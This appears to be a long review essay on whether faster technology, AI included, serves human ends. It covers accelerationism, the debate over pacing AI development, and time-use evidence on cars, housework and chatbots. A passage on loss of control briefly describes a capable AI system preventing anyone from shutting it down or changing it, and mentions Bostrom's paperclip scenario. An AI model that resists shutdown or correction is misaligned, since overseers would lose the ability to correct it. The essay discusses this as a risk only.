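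Alexander distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. Static efficiency compares output with input, as an engineer does with a steam engine. Dynamic efficiency means growth in power, without any such comparison. When British officials worried about "national efficiency" around 1900, they counted army recruits who were unfit to serve, but they wanted a powerful Britain, and no ratio defined that. In Alexander's view, AI may be inefficient in the static sense but very efficient in the dynamic sense, because it brings its owners wealth and influence. The friendly manner of chatbots also fits this account. Ellul described propaganda and similar methods as ways to remove human resistance, and an interface that sounds like a person makes people more willing to use the system.

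Total electricity use can rise even as each answer takes less energy, so the totals don't show that AI is inefficient in the ordinary sense. If engineers cut the energy for each answer to a tenth and people then ask thirty times as many questions, total use triples. The same arithmetic applies to the claim that no time is saved, because each task can take fewer hours while the number of tasks grows.

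"Dynamic efficiency" also stretches the word "efficiency" too far, since Alexander doesn't specify what the power is for. The idea is better understood as the displacement claim, with power as the means. That is a serious possibility for AI companies, but their growth alone can't establish it, because a company that plans to cure diseases might build the same data center as a company with no plan at all.

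### Had people already lost control?

Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, criticizes people who warn that AI might escape human control, mainly the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Bostrom's best-known example is a system that is told to make paperclips and converts the whole planet into a paperclip factory, a larger version of Wiener's bottle factory. Heystee doesn't dismiss the danger but thinks these warnings come too late, because society is already organized for maximum efficiency and no longer serves human ends.

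On this view, Bostrom and the Center make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine that might go wrong, but the drive for efficiency runs through schools, offices and governments and cannot be switched off. They assume that people can still steer AI toward good uses, but the forces behind it "do not listen" to calls for a pause. They also treat the loss of control as a future event. Heystee avoids the word "rogue" because it suggests an enemy, while most people cooperate willingly with the technological society that trained them.

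Heystee takes most of this from Ellul, along with the problem that almost nothing could count as evidence against it. Two of the supporting claims are easier to check. Heystee repeats Ellul's argument that society could not have had nuclear energy without first building the atomic bomb. But the first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and countries such as Canada and Japan have built nuclear power stations without building a bomb. American officials paid for the Chicago reactor because they wanted a bomb, so military aims shaped the path, but that reflected their priorities rather than a necessary technical sequence. Heystee also suggests that AI grew out of the need to process ever more data, not out of curiosity or financial incentives. That explains some image recognition, but not why researchers spent decades on checkers,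 chess and Go, or why investors pay for data centers in the hope of profit.

The larger problem is that "out of control" covers two different conditions. Americans who tolerated exploding steamboats had neglected a problem they could still correct, and eventually did. A very capable AI system that prevented anyone from shutting it down or changing it would remove that ability. Treating the two conditions as the same obscures the best reason to act before the second occurs, which is that people could not correct it afterward.

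Heystee rightly notes that advice to give AI human values assumes people have chosen their present values freely and would be happy to see them spread, a point the warnings tend to skip. If a company mostly values growth and market share, a system that obeys it perfectly will pursue those goals.

### Aligned with what economy?

*The Economic Alignment Problem of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) develops that worry without Ellul's fatalism. It presents alignment as partly an economic problem, because companies are building advanced AI in an economy that depends on growth. Even if engineers make a system do what its owner wants, competition and investors will push the owner toward uses that increase output, including some that harm people or the environment. The claim comes from Rosa's idea that modern societies have to grow to stay as they are, and from Marcuse's criticism of the interests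 that control production. AI adds a means of pursuing growth that could need less and less help from people who might object.

The paper borrows its remedies from post-growth economics, whose supporters want economies to provide a good life without relying on rising output. These remedies include caps on resource use and satisficing, which means aiming for enough of something instead of the maximum. Satisficing would have saved Wiener's factory owner, who could have told the machines to stop at the number of bottles he could sell. But a competitor who maximizes may take his customers, so the rule works best when it binds everyone.

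Military rivalry, like the pursuit of economic growth, can also push countries to develop technology quickly. The American government built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first, and economic growth had little to do with it. Two hostile countries with stagnant economies could still race to build AI. Reforming the economy would remove one reason for haste but leave the military one.

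### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most concrete version of the deliberation claim about AI. They argue that once AI systems can do most research, including AI research, they could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. The human research workforce grows by a few percent a year, whereas people can copy AI systems as fast as they can supply the chips to run them.

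To illustrate how advanced AI could speed up change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. About eight months would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. By the same arithmetic, an American president would face forty years of change in a single term. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a series of hard-to-reverse decisions on matters such as new weapons, who may claim resources in space, and whether digital minds have rights.

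They worry that technology would speed up and institutions wouldn't, which is close to Scheuerman's argument about parliaments. If legislatures, courts and human judgment also sped up tenfold, the compressed century would be no harder to manage than the original. They don't say that faster progress is worse in itself. Much of it would be welcome, and a cure that arrives nine years early saves everyone who would have died of the disease in the meantime. They therefore recommend preparation more than delay, including safeguards against a small group seizing power and AI tools that help people reason and negotiate.

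The size of the gap depends on what slows the inventions down. A drug needs clinical trials and a new kind of reactor has to be built, however quickly software produces the design. If such delays are common, a century's worth of inventions will take longer than a decade to arrive, and institutions will have more time. The gap is largest for software, persuasion and surveillance, which people can use with equipment they already have.

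AI could also make institutions faster, which earlier critics of speed did not have to consider. A parliament might use it to compare thousands of public comments in an afternoon or to test a draft law for loopholes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people can't leave every problem to better AI, because some decisions, such as who controls the most capable systems, will come before it arrives. An AI adviser could speed up much public debate without settling which end to choose, the same limit Weber set for science. People often find out what they want only by living with the results. For example, parents who wonder whether children should grow up with AI companions will learn a lot from watching the first children who do, over the eighteen years it takes them to grow up.

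## The case for speed

Some defenders of speed don't think it needs a purpose. In *The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism*, Marinetti (1909) describes racing through the streets with his friends until two cyclists get in his way, wobbling like arguments that are "equally convincing but nevertheless contradictory." He is furious with them, but when he swerves and lands upside down in a muddy ditch, he is overjoyed. He calls a roaring car more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, a Greek statue in the Louvre, and he glorifies war and "scorn for woman." He answers an imagined objection with "We don't want to understand!"

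Marinetti wants speed for its own sake, so the displacement claim, that people have mistaken a means for an end, doesn't apply to him. A critic has to argue that speed isn't worth wanting in itself.

Few modern defenders of speed agree with Marinetti. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closest in style. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he lists Marinetti among his patron saints and adapts a passage about attacking the unknown. But Andreessen defends speed as a means, arguing that societies, "like sharks, grow or die," and that "everything good is downstream of growth," including knowledge and well-being.

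Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among technologists on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote with a colleague that it follows the "will of the universe" toward civilizations that capture more energy. Supporters often measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use. On this scale, as on Henry Adams's coal curve, wasted power counts as progress. Even if physics favors civilizations that use more energy, that isn't a reason to help create them. Supporters also have more ordinary reasons, such as cheap energy and longer lives, which deserve a more serious response.

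### Delay costs lives

404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* quotes Andreessen's claims that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder." *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the same case more calmly, arguing that faster AI would bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. It rejects some opponents' claim that effects over the next billion years matter more, because in almost every other area people accept that such distant consequences are too hard to predict.

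The fall in child mortality is strong evidence for this argument. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before their fifth birthday, and today fewer than one in twenty-five do. Economic growth and new technology account for much of the decline. Parents of a sick child already know what a cure is for, and telling them that society has lost sight of its ends doesn't help them.

The critics can accept all of this and still ask whether faster technological development in general brings cures sooner. As 404 Media points out, Andreessen is arguing with a straw man, since nearly everyone likes technology in the abstract. Cures come from particular lines of research, and investors may prefer others. Andreessen's firm, for example, was an early investor in Instagram. If failing to develop a lifesaving technology is murder, then so is funding a photo app when the money could have gone to a malaria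 vaccine.

Cancer research shows how a preference for quick results can also push research in a worse direction, even when everyone agrees on the goal. Drug companies usually file for a patent before they test a drug on people, so every year of trials uses up a year of protected sales. A trial in advanced prostate cancer may take about three years, because many of the patients die in that time, while a trial in early prostate cancer can take eighteen. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies ran far more trials for late cancers than for early ones. They estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The estimate depends on their assumption that this research would have been about as successful as the research companies did do, which nobody can check.

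Accelerationists can reply that AI differs from other technologies because it is so general. A system that speeds up all research also speeds up research on early cancers, so nobody has to choose in advance which field to speed up. This makes the case for fast AI stronger than the case for fast technology as a whole. But computing time is limited, and somebody still decides how much goes to biology and how much to advertising. Economists have also tried to weigh the lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe, and their results depend heavily on how likely they think catastrophe is.

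### A society without a purpose

Andreessen also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can collect the knowledge of what people need because it is scattered among millions of them. Hayek thought common rules can hold a free society together without common goals. Two people can buy the same phone, one to call a grandmother and the other to trade shares, and its maker doesn't have to decide which use is better. The hawk lovers in Heyne's story got their sanctuary in the same way, by buying a mountain.

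This argument starts from Horkheimer's complaint but reaches the opposite conclusion. If reason can't show which ends are best, as Weber thought, then people who disagree should be free to live by different ones, and a government that declares the purpose of society will have to overrule some of them. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, with the rest going to everyone else.

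The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, answer the case for speed in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that companies choose technologies that raise profits, which aren't always the ones that do the most good. Machines that give workers new tasks make their work more valuable and tend to raise wages, but machines that only replace workers may not, especially if they do the job hardly any better. Acemoglu calls replacing workers with such machines "so-so automation." Self-checkout tills are a favorite example, because the customer does the cashier's job and the shop sells about as much as before.

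Taxes can make this worse. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxes labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at around 5 percent. Suppose that, before tax, a worker does a job for $10 and a machine does it for $11. With a 25 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on machines, the company pays $12.50 for the worker or $11.55 for the machine, so it buys the machine. That makes sense for the company, but the country spends $1 more before tax to get the same result.

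Acemoglu and Johnson's historical evidence comes largely from Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker there rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages caught up after railways created new kinds of work and workers gained more bargaining power. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute more than half of the change in the US wage structure since 1980 to the automation of tasks that some groups of workers used to do.

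A cautious economist might not rest the whole reply on this evidence, because other things also held British wages down, including a long war with France and expensive food. Companies that automate can also end up hiring. A study of Spanish manufacturers found that firms that bought robots went on to employ more people, while competitors that didn't buy them lost jobs. Much of *Power and Progress* is also a complaint about how unfairly the gains are shared, but in the tax example the country as a whole loses.

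A follower of Hayek will say that the government caused that loss and should stop taxing work so heavily. This is fair, but if taxes caused the loss, then laws help to set the direction of innovation. Patent rules that favor treatments for late-stage cancers do so too. Legislators can't avoid influencing which technologies are profitable, so they might as well consider what results they want.

Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, answers accelerationists with a line from Ivan Illich: "An unlimited rate of change makes lawful community meaningless." Illich's point is especially awkward for Hayek's argument, because people can pursue their own purposes under common rules only if those rules stay the same long enough to plan around. For example, someone deciding whether to spend six years training as a radiologist needs some idea of what the law will let a machine do by the time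 they finish.

### Finding out what a tool is for

A committee that required every invention to have a purpose in advance would have approved the phonograph as office equipment and might have rejected the laser. When Thomas Edison listed the likely uses of his phonograph in 1878, he put dictation first and music fourth. After Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. People now use lasers to carry internet traffic, read barcodes and correct eyesight.

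People often have to use a technology to learn what it is good for, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to settle the ends first. Simmel said that what matters about electric light is what it makes visible, but people have to switch it on to find out what that is. Even an investment in something frivolous, such as a photo app, may turn out to be more valuable than it looked. Engineers developed graphics chips to make video games look better, and researchers later discovered that the chips were well suited to training neural networks.

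But people found these uses by trying the tools for years, and they could ignore the uses that didn't work out. The argument therefore supports trying many different technologies, with time to learn from each, rather than developing one as fast as possible. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond making a related point. Hammond says that human delays between AI releases have so far given researchers and society time to explore what each model can do. He expects that once AI does all the work of developing AI, an advance that used to take three to six months could happen every 24 hours. Hammond is mostly worried about safety, but at that speed people would also have no time to learn what each model was good for before the next one replaced it.

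### Who is asking?

Andreessen's manifesto lists "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" among its enemies, as The Conversation's *A new Silicon Valley manifesto reveals the bleak dangerous philosophy* notes. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) quotes its description of another enemy, the unelected expert who is "playing God" with other people's lives. On this view, people who ask what technology is for usually have an answer ready and want to impose it.

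Some of the critics have given people reason to suspect that they put their own judgment of what is worthwhile above everyone else's. Gandhi thought he knew which journeys were worth making. Marcuse thought that workers who said they wanted a new car couldn't yet be trusted to know what they wanted, and a worker might reasonably ask why Marcuse's judgment should be trusted instead.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) finds much of the worry behind the call reasonable but "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism. Ben Goertzel, who has worked for decades on AI with human-level generality, doesn't claim to be free of such motives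 himself. He rejects the idea that the world needs to get this technology into the right hands, because he thinks everyone has good and bad tendencies. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the call may be sincere but says a slower pace would also serve the leading companies' strategic interests.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this distrust but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harms more likely, but says Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared outside monitors at his company to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that banks listen to regulators because the government can punish them. Karpf therefore wants someone outside the industry to steer, whereas Goertzel distrusts the search for the right person.

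Self-interest is a reason to check a proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in AI companies that would earn less if they had to slow down. Going fast doesn't leave everyone free to choose either, because people who build a technology and release it to a billion users have made a decision for those users. For this reason, The Conversation describes Andreessen's own position as a kind of technocracy based on economic and technical power. In *To Race or to Rein*, Magnus-Johnston suspects that the market's "spontaneous order" may simply be whatever order the owner of the most powerful AI prefers.

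James Magnus-Johnston, who teaches at a Mennonite university in Canada, cites the Amish as an example of people who decide together which tools to use. They judge each tool by its effect on family and mutual aid. Some groups refuse cars because members who could easily drive away would stop depending on their neighbors. Some allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane, where it can't interrupt dinner. He says their economy is often prosperous.

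The Amish example shows that asking "what for?" can lead to practical decisions. But it also raises a concern about freedom, because the community decides for its members. Young Amish adults can at least choose whether to join, and those who don't like the rules can live somewhere else. A country that made the same sort of decision about AI, or let a few companies make it, would be deciding for people who never agreed to its way of life and have nowhere else to go.

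### Fast, but in which direction?

Marx thought workers had to learn "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital," as Magnus-Johnston recalls. The political theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek built a program on that distinction in their 2013 "#Accelerate" manifesto. They complain that capitalism directs technology toward "needlessly narrow ends," such as slightly better consumer gadgets. They describe the speed people experience as a "brain-dead onrush" within limits that never change. They think real acceleration would also involve navigation. In their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, they set out their goals, demanding full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income for everyone.

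Williams and Srnicek agree with Andreessen about machines and with Marcuse about what they could do for people. But they have trouble explaining who would direct technological development. One of their examples is Cybersyn, a network that Chile's socialist government built in the early 1970s to help manage state industries. A military coup ended the project in 1973, so nobody knows whether it could have run an economy. Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism who gave the movement its name, writes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that very few accelerationists of this kind seem to be left.

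In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought it might be impossible to stop a technology for good, but that people could still change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, people will be safer if a cheap way to make vaccines arrives before a cheap way to make viruses, even if both would arrive by the same year in either order.

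It is often hard to tell which kind of technology one is speeding up. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them mainly concerned with safety, showed how to train AI systems from human judgments of their behavior. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success sped up the AI race.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism." He shares most of Andreessen's enthusiasm but writes that "not just magnitude but also direction matters." His version, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, favors technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as air filters that remove viruses and software with fewer security flaws. He thinks defense also protects freedom. Switzerland's mountains helped its people govern themselves, and he would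 like technology to give everyone that kind of protection.

Buterin comes closest to satisfying both Hayek and the critics. He chooses a direction for technology without telling people how to live, because a person with clean air and a secure computer can use them for almost any purpose. But his line between defense and attack is often blurred. An AI that finds security flaws, for example, helps whichever side uses it first. Although he supports acceleration, he also accepts that defense may not come in time. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

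### Slowing down to go faster

Rao (2026) goes further in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* and presents pacing as an accelerationist policy. The essay appeared on September 13, in the same week as Amodei's call. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI," adapts a saying from military training, where recruits who rush a drill make mistakes and finish later than those who take care.

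Gene therapy shows how haste can delay a field. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators found serious violations and stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and the field struggled for years to recover. American regulators didn't approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Nobody knows how much sooner that approval would have come if the researchers had been more careful, because the treatments also had scientific problems. But even someone who cares only about speed has reason to accept a one-year delay that prevents a five-year setback.

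Justifying a slower pace by the speed it eventually brings does not answer the critics' question about what the speed is for. Gene therapy had a clear purpose before anyone slowed down, whereas a race to superintelligence might have no purpose beyond winning, even if it went more smoothly.

Many supporters of pacing AI development still want rapid progress. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Should we pace AI self improvement* breaks their case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down would help. It also warns that slowing AI progress "should not be taken lightly." Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, told his readers he has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "much faster than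 even today's rate." Zvi says that those who signed mostly want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do. Both groups want better doctors and better science, but they disagree about what happens when AI starts to improve itself. The opponents mostly don't expect the results to be as extreme.

Other opponents of slowing down fear that China would take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. As AI does more of the work, computing power increasingly takes the place of researchers. Parrack considers several ways the advantage could disappear, including a failure of the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. Even if he is right that the United States could slow down without being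 overtaken, the two governments would still have to decide what they wanted a lead for.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development proceeds, and complains that nobody knows how it would work. This lets opponents attack plans that nobody has proposed, and supporters promise benefits that no actual plan would deliver. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht criticizes the accelerationists for "regulatory nihilism," but wants their project to survive.

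Zvi accepts that pacing would let some people decide part of humanity's course, and says this is a reason to work out how to do it well. He asks those who want nobody in charge what they expect to happen if one company's AI pulls far ahead of the rest and outperforms people at nearly everything. Andreessen's distrust of unelected experts is a good reason to involve voters and courts in decisions about pacing, since unelected executives would otherwise make them.

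## Time-use records: whether faster tools free time

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes made a forecast that can be checked against time-use records. He predicted that within a century people in the richer countries would live four to eight times as well and need to do very little work to sustain it. He thought most people would be unhappy with nothing to do, so the problem would be finding enough work for them. He suggested spreading the work thinly, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

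Keynes expected people to stop working so hard because some wants have a limit. A family can have enough to eat regardless of what its neighbors have, though it may never be satisfied with how much richer it is than they are. Once most people had enough, he thought, they would "once more value ends above means." Until then they would have to go on honoring greed, because it was useful. He criticized the "purposive" man, who cares only about the distant results of what he does. In Keynes's example, such a man doesn't love his cat, only its kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens.

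He was right about income. Output per person in Britain and the United States is now between four and eight times what it was in 1930. But employed Americans still average about 35 hours of paid work a week over the year, and employed Germans about 26. If a grandparent worked 48 hours a week, a grandchild who produces eight times as much per hour could match that output in six hours. People took some of the gain as shorter weeks, holidays and retirement, but most of it as goods.

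This is weak evidence that new demands take up the time faster tools save. A family that works long hours to pay for central heating may think the heating is worth the work. Records of how people used a particular tool are a better test.

### How fast is a car?

Illich (1973), in *Energy and Equity*, calculated the speed of a car by dividing the miles a man drives in a year by all the hours the car costs him. He counted time spent driving, sitting in traffic and parking, and also time spent at work earning the money for payments, fuel, insurance and fines. By his figures, a typical American man gave his car more than 1,600 hours a year and traveled 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. The calculation is:

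effective speed = miles ÷ (hours driving + hours parking and waiting + yearly cost ÷ hourly pay)

Illich lists the items but not how many hours each one takes. If the man averages 25 miles an hour, he drives for 300 hours a year. If he spends another 100 hours parking and waiting, that leaves 1,200 hours to earn the cost of the car, or 60 percent of a 2,000-hour working year. Few people can have spent that much of their pay on a car, since American households usually spend 15 to 20 percent of their budgets on all transport. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions, always for 7,500 miles a year.

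| Assumption | Hours traveling and parking | Hours earning the cost | Effective speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illich's total | 400 | 1,200 | 4.7 |
| Car costs a fifth of pay | 400 | 400 | 9.4 |
| Same car, half the pay | 400 | 800 | 6.3 |
| Same car, three times the pay | 400 | 133 | 14.1 |
| Car costs a fifth of pay, twice the road speed | 250 | 400 | 11.5 |
| Bicycle at 10 mph | 750 | 30 | 9.6 |

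On moderate assumptions, when the hours spent earning the money to drive are counted, the car is about as fast as a bicycle and twice as fast as Illich said. Two of his points hold up well. The same car is more than twice as fast for a well-paid driver as for a badly paid one, so making driving cheap for everyone would not give everyone equal speed. Doubling the speed on the road saves the driver 150 hours a year, but it raises the effective speed by less than a quarter because the hours spent earning stay the same. If the faster car costs more than 150 extra hours of pay a year, buying it loses time.

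Illich called speed counterproductive when it takes more time from a society as a whole than it saves. He put the threshold at 15 miles an hour, and wrote that beyond some critical speed nobody can save time "without forcing another to lose it." He admitted that his information was limited, and the figure of 15 doesn't follow from his calculation. A full train going 60 miles an hour can save time for everyone on board without taking any from people who walk.

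His comparison with walkers is also less favorable to them than it looks. He says that people in countries without a transport industry spend 3 to 8 percent of their time getting around, against 28 percent for Americans. If he means waking hours, as his figures suggest, the walkers cover roughly 600 to 1,600 miles a year. The American spends more time traveling but goes at least four times as far.

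Illich answers that many of these miles benefit no one. Once most people have cars, planners put hospitals and schools where only drivers can easily reach them, and doctors stop making house calls. Someone who now drives eight miles to a clinic travels farther than a grandparent whom the doctor visited at home, but is no better off. This is a good argument, but Illich would need to know how many trips are like the one to the clinic and how many benefit the traveler, like a drive to the sea.

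### An hour a day on the road

Travel surveys are among the records that best fit the claim that faster tools save no time. In the 1970s the transport analyst Yacov Zahavi found that travelers in rich and poor cities spent similar amounts of time traveling, a little over an hour a day. In British surveys, the average person traveled about 4,500 miles a year in the early 1970s and about 7,000 by the mid-2000s, but spent around an hour a day doing it in both periods.

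By these figures, average speed rose from about 12 to about 19 miles an hour. People would have saved some 21 minutes a day if they had travelled the same distances as before, but they used all of that time to travel further.

The same surveys count against Illich's stronger claim that time spent on transport grows with the speed of the fastest vehicles. Travel time didn't grow, although the surveys leave out the hours people work to pay for their travel. In a 2004 review of the research, Patricia Mokhtarian and Cynthia Chen found that travel time varies a good deal with people's income, work and neighborhood, and looks constant only when averaged across whole populations.

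People may have been glad to use the 21 minutes this way. A faster road lets someone take a better job or rent a cheaper house further out. But it can also lead the village shop to close, and then its customers have to drive. The survey records both changes only as extra miles.

### Washing machines and housework

The sociologist Joann Vanek's 1974 *Scientific American* article, "Time Spent in Housework", reported that American women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as women had fifty years before, despite electricity, running water and household appliances. Vanek compared a 1965 national survey with twelve earlier studies, most of them from the 1920s and 1930s. Researchers in the earlier studies had asked thousands of housewives, mainly on farms, to write down everything they did for a week. The women averaged about 52 hours of housework.

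The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained how faster tools could fail to free time in *More Work for Mother* (1983) and in a shorter article, *Less Work For Mother?*, for the magazine Invention & Technology. American housewives spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. Families had started to change their underwear daily and their sheets more often. By the 1980s, Cowan says, a housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had.

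Higher standards were only part of the reason. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of servants fell from about nine per hundred households to about six, so many women with a new vacuum cleaner were doing work that they had once paid a maid to do. Electric washing machines also put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. Cars added a new job, because grocers and doctors no longer had to go to their customers. By the 1970s housewives spent about one working day a week driving and shopping, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. A medical practice had to pay for the doctor's travel time but not for the mother's. Illich's clinic example describes a similar shift, but here it is clearer who gained the hours.

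The machines did save labor, but a diary study of housewives can't show this because it leaves out the maids and laundresses who no longer did the work.

### How far did housework fall?

In *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, Ramey (2008) estimated hours of housework and family care across the whole century, correcting for early diarists who weren't typical. Married women without jobs did an estimated 58 hours a week in 1900, 52.5 in 1960 and 45 in 2005. For all women aged 18 to 64, the estimates are 47 hours in 1900, 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005.

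Some economists had believed in a much steeper fall. Stanley Lebergott's widely cited estimate put the drop in housewives' work at about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey traced this estimate to a misread table in a 1917 dissertation. The table gave 102 hours a week for everyone in the household, including servants, and 56 for the housewife. Lebergott's other source was a writer who had made up the hours for a hypothetical example.

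Ramey's own early figures come from an equation, fitted to 1920s diaries, that predicts housework from a woman's education and the number and ages of her children. Ramey applied it to the families of each decade, so the figures can't show any effect that appliances had before 1965. Despite this weakness, there are two good reasons to trust the figures. The equation's figure for 1960 is very close to what the national survey measured in 1965, and women in the 1920s who had electricity and plumbing spent as long on housework as women who had neither.

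That second comparison, of women with and without the tools, is close to an ideal test. A 1943 study in small Mississippi towns provides a more extreme version. Black and white homemakers there both worked about 53 hours a week, although only 2 of the 39 poorest black families had a kitchen sink. Richer families also had more rooms to clean and more clothes to wash, so a sink may still have saved time. But the result suggests that women used their machines to keep cleaner and better-fed households rather than to gain free time.

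Between 1965 and 1975, housewives' work fell by eight hours a week. Smaller families explain only about one of those hours. Three came from laundry and clothing care, and two from cooking and washing up. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester reduced housework where the vacuum cleaner had not, but thinks the contraceptive pill and the women's movement may also explain the drop. Polyester is an interesting candidate because it largely removes the need to iron, whereas people can respond to a faster iron by ironing more shirts.

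More recently, Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the original diaries of rural women, many of which had turned up in the US National Archives, and concluded that Vanek was wrong. Their comparison covers 85 years, including the decades after 1965, when everyone agrees that hours fell. The answer also depends on what counts as housework. Women in the 1960s spent less time on food and clothes than women in the 1920s, and more on shopping, driving and looking after people. The tools saved time on cooking and laundry, but before 1965 they saved much less time across all the work a household needs.

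Men took over some of the housework that women gave up, and their own total rose by 13 hours a week over the century. Across the whole population, including children and old people, Americans did about two hours more housework a week per person in 2005 than in 1900. Many women also moved from housework into paid jobs. Cowan argues that most did so because they needed the money, and that appliances made it physically possible to do both housework and a paid job. If so, appliances helped these women earn an income but did not give them more leisure.

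### More leisure after 1965

The best evidence against the claim that faster tools save no time comes from Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, who linked five American surveys taken between 1965 and 2003. They held age, education and family type constant, so an aging population can't explain the trend. By their preferred definition of leisure, men gained 7.9 hours a week and women 6.0. Men did less paid work, while women did about five hours more a week but cut their housework by eleven.

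Much of the gain in leisure depended on how lunch was classified. Ramey (2007), in *How Much has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?*, pointed out that the original study counted lunch and coffee breaks as work in the earlier surveys but nearly all of them as leisure in 2003. Correcting this halves the fall in paid work, from 4.5 hours to 2.2. The study also treated yard work as a chore until 2003 and as leisure after that. With these and other corrections, the gain is one to four hours a week for men and three to five for women.

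Even the smaller figures refute the strongest form of the claim, that new demands take up all the time that tools save. A gain of three hours a week is nearly four working weeks a year. But nobody has shown that tools produced the gain. Adults with less education gained the most leisure, and some of them may have had more time because they couldn't find enough work, rather than because tools such as washing machines saved them time.

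The gain in free time is awkward for the critics because it came in the decades when they say life was speeding up. Defenders of speed have to explain why it was so small when American output per hour more than doubled over the same period.

### Why people feel rushed anyway

John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey found from time diaries that Americans' free time rose by about five hours a week between 1965 and 1985. But the share who said in surveys that they always felt rushed rose from about a quarter in 1965 to 38 percent in 1992.

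One explanation is that some people lost free time, which the average doesn't show. Jerry Jacobs and Kathleen Gerson calculated that American married couples together did about 53 hours of paid work a week in 1970 and 63 in 2000, mostly because more wives had jobs. Parents in such couples had good reason to feel rushed, while retired people and men without work raised the average amount of free time.

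Income also seems to affect time pressure. In 2007 the economists Daniel Hamermesh and Jungmin Lee compared surveys from several countries and found that people with higher incomes complained more about lack of time than people with lower incomes who worked the same hours. A higher income lets people afford more activities but gives them no more hours to do them in. This fits both Rosa's account of why people get busier and Wajcman's objection that time pressure is not the same for everyone.

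Feeling rushed is unpleasant whatever causes it, but it doesn't show that a tool failed to save time, because people can feel rushed even during the hours the tool saved.

### What became of the time AI saved

AI chatbots allow a cleaner test than washing machines did, because researchers could start collecting records almost as soon as people had the tool. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose eleven occupations in which chatbots should help most, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then checked whether hours changed differently for workers who adopted chatbots than for similar workers who hadn't.

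The difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reported an average saving of 3 percent of working time, or about 67 minutes in a 37-hour Danish week. If people had worked 67 minutes less each week, the records would show it.

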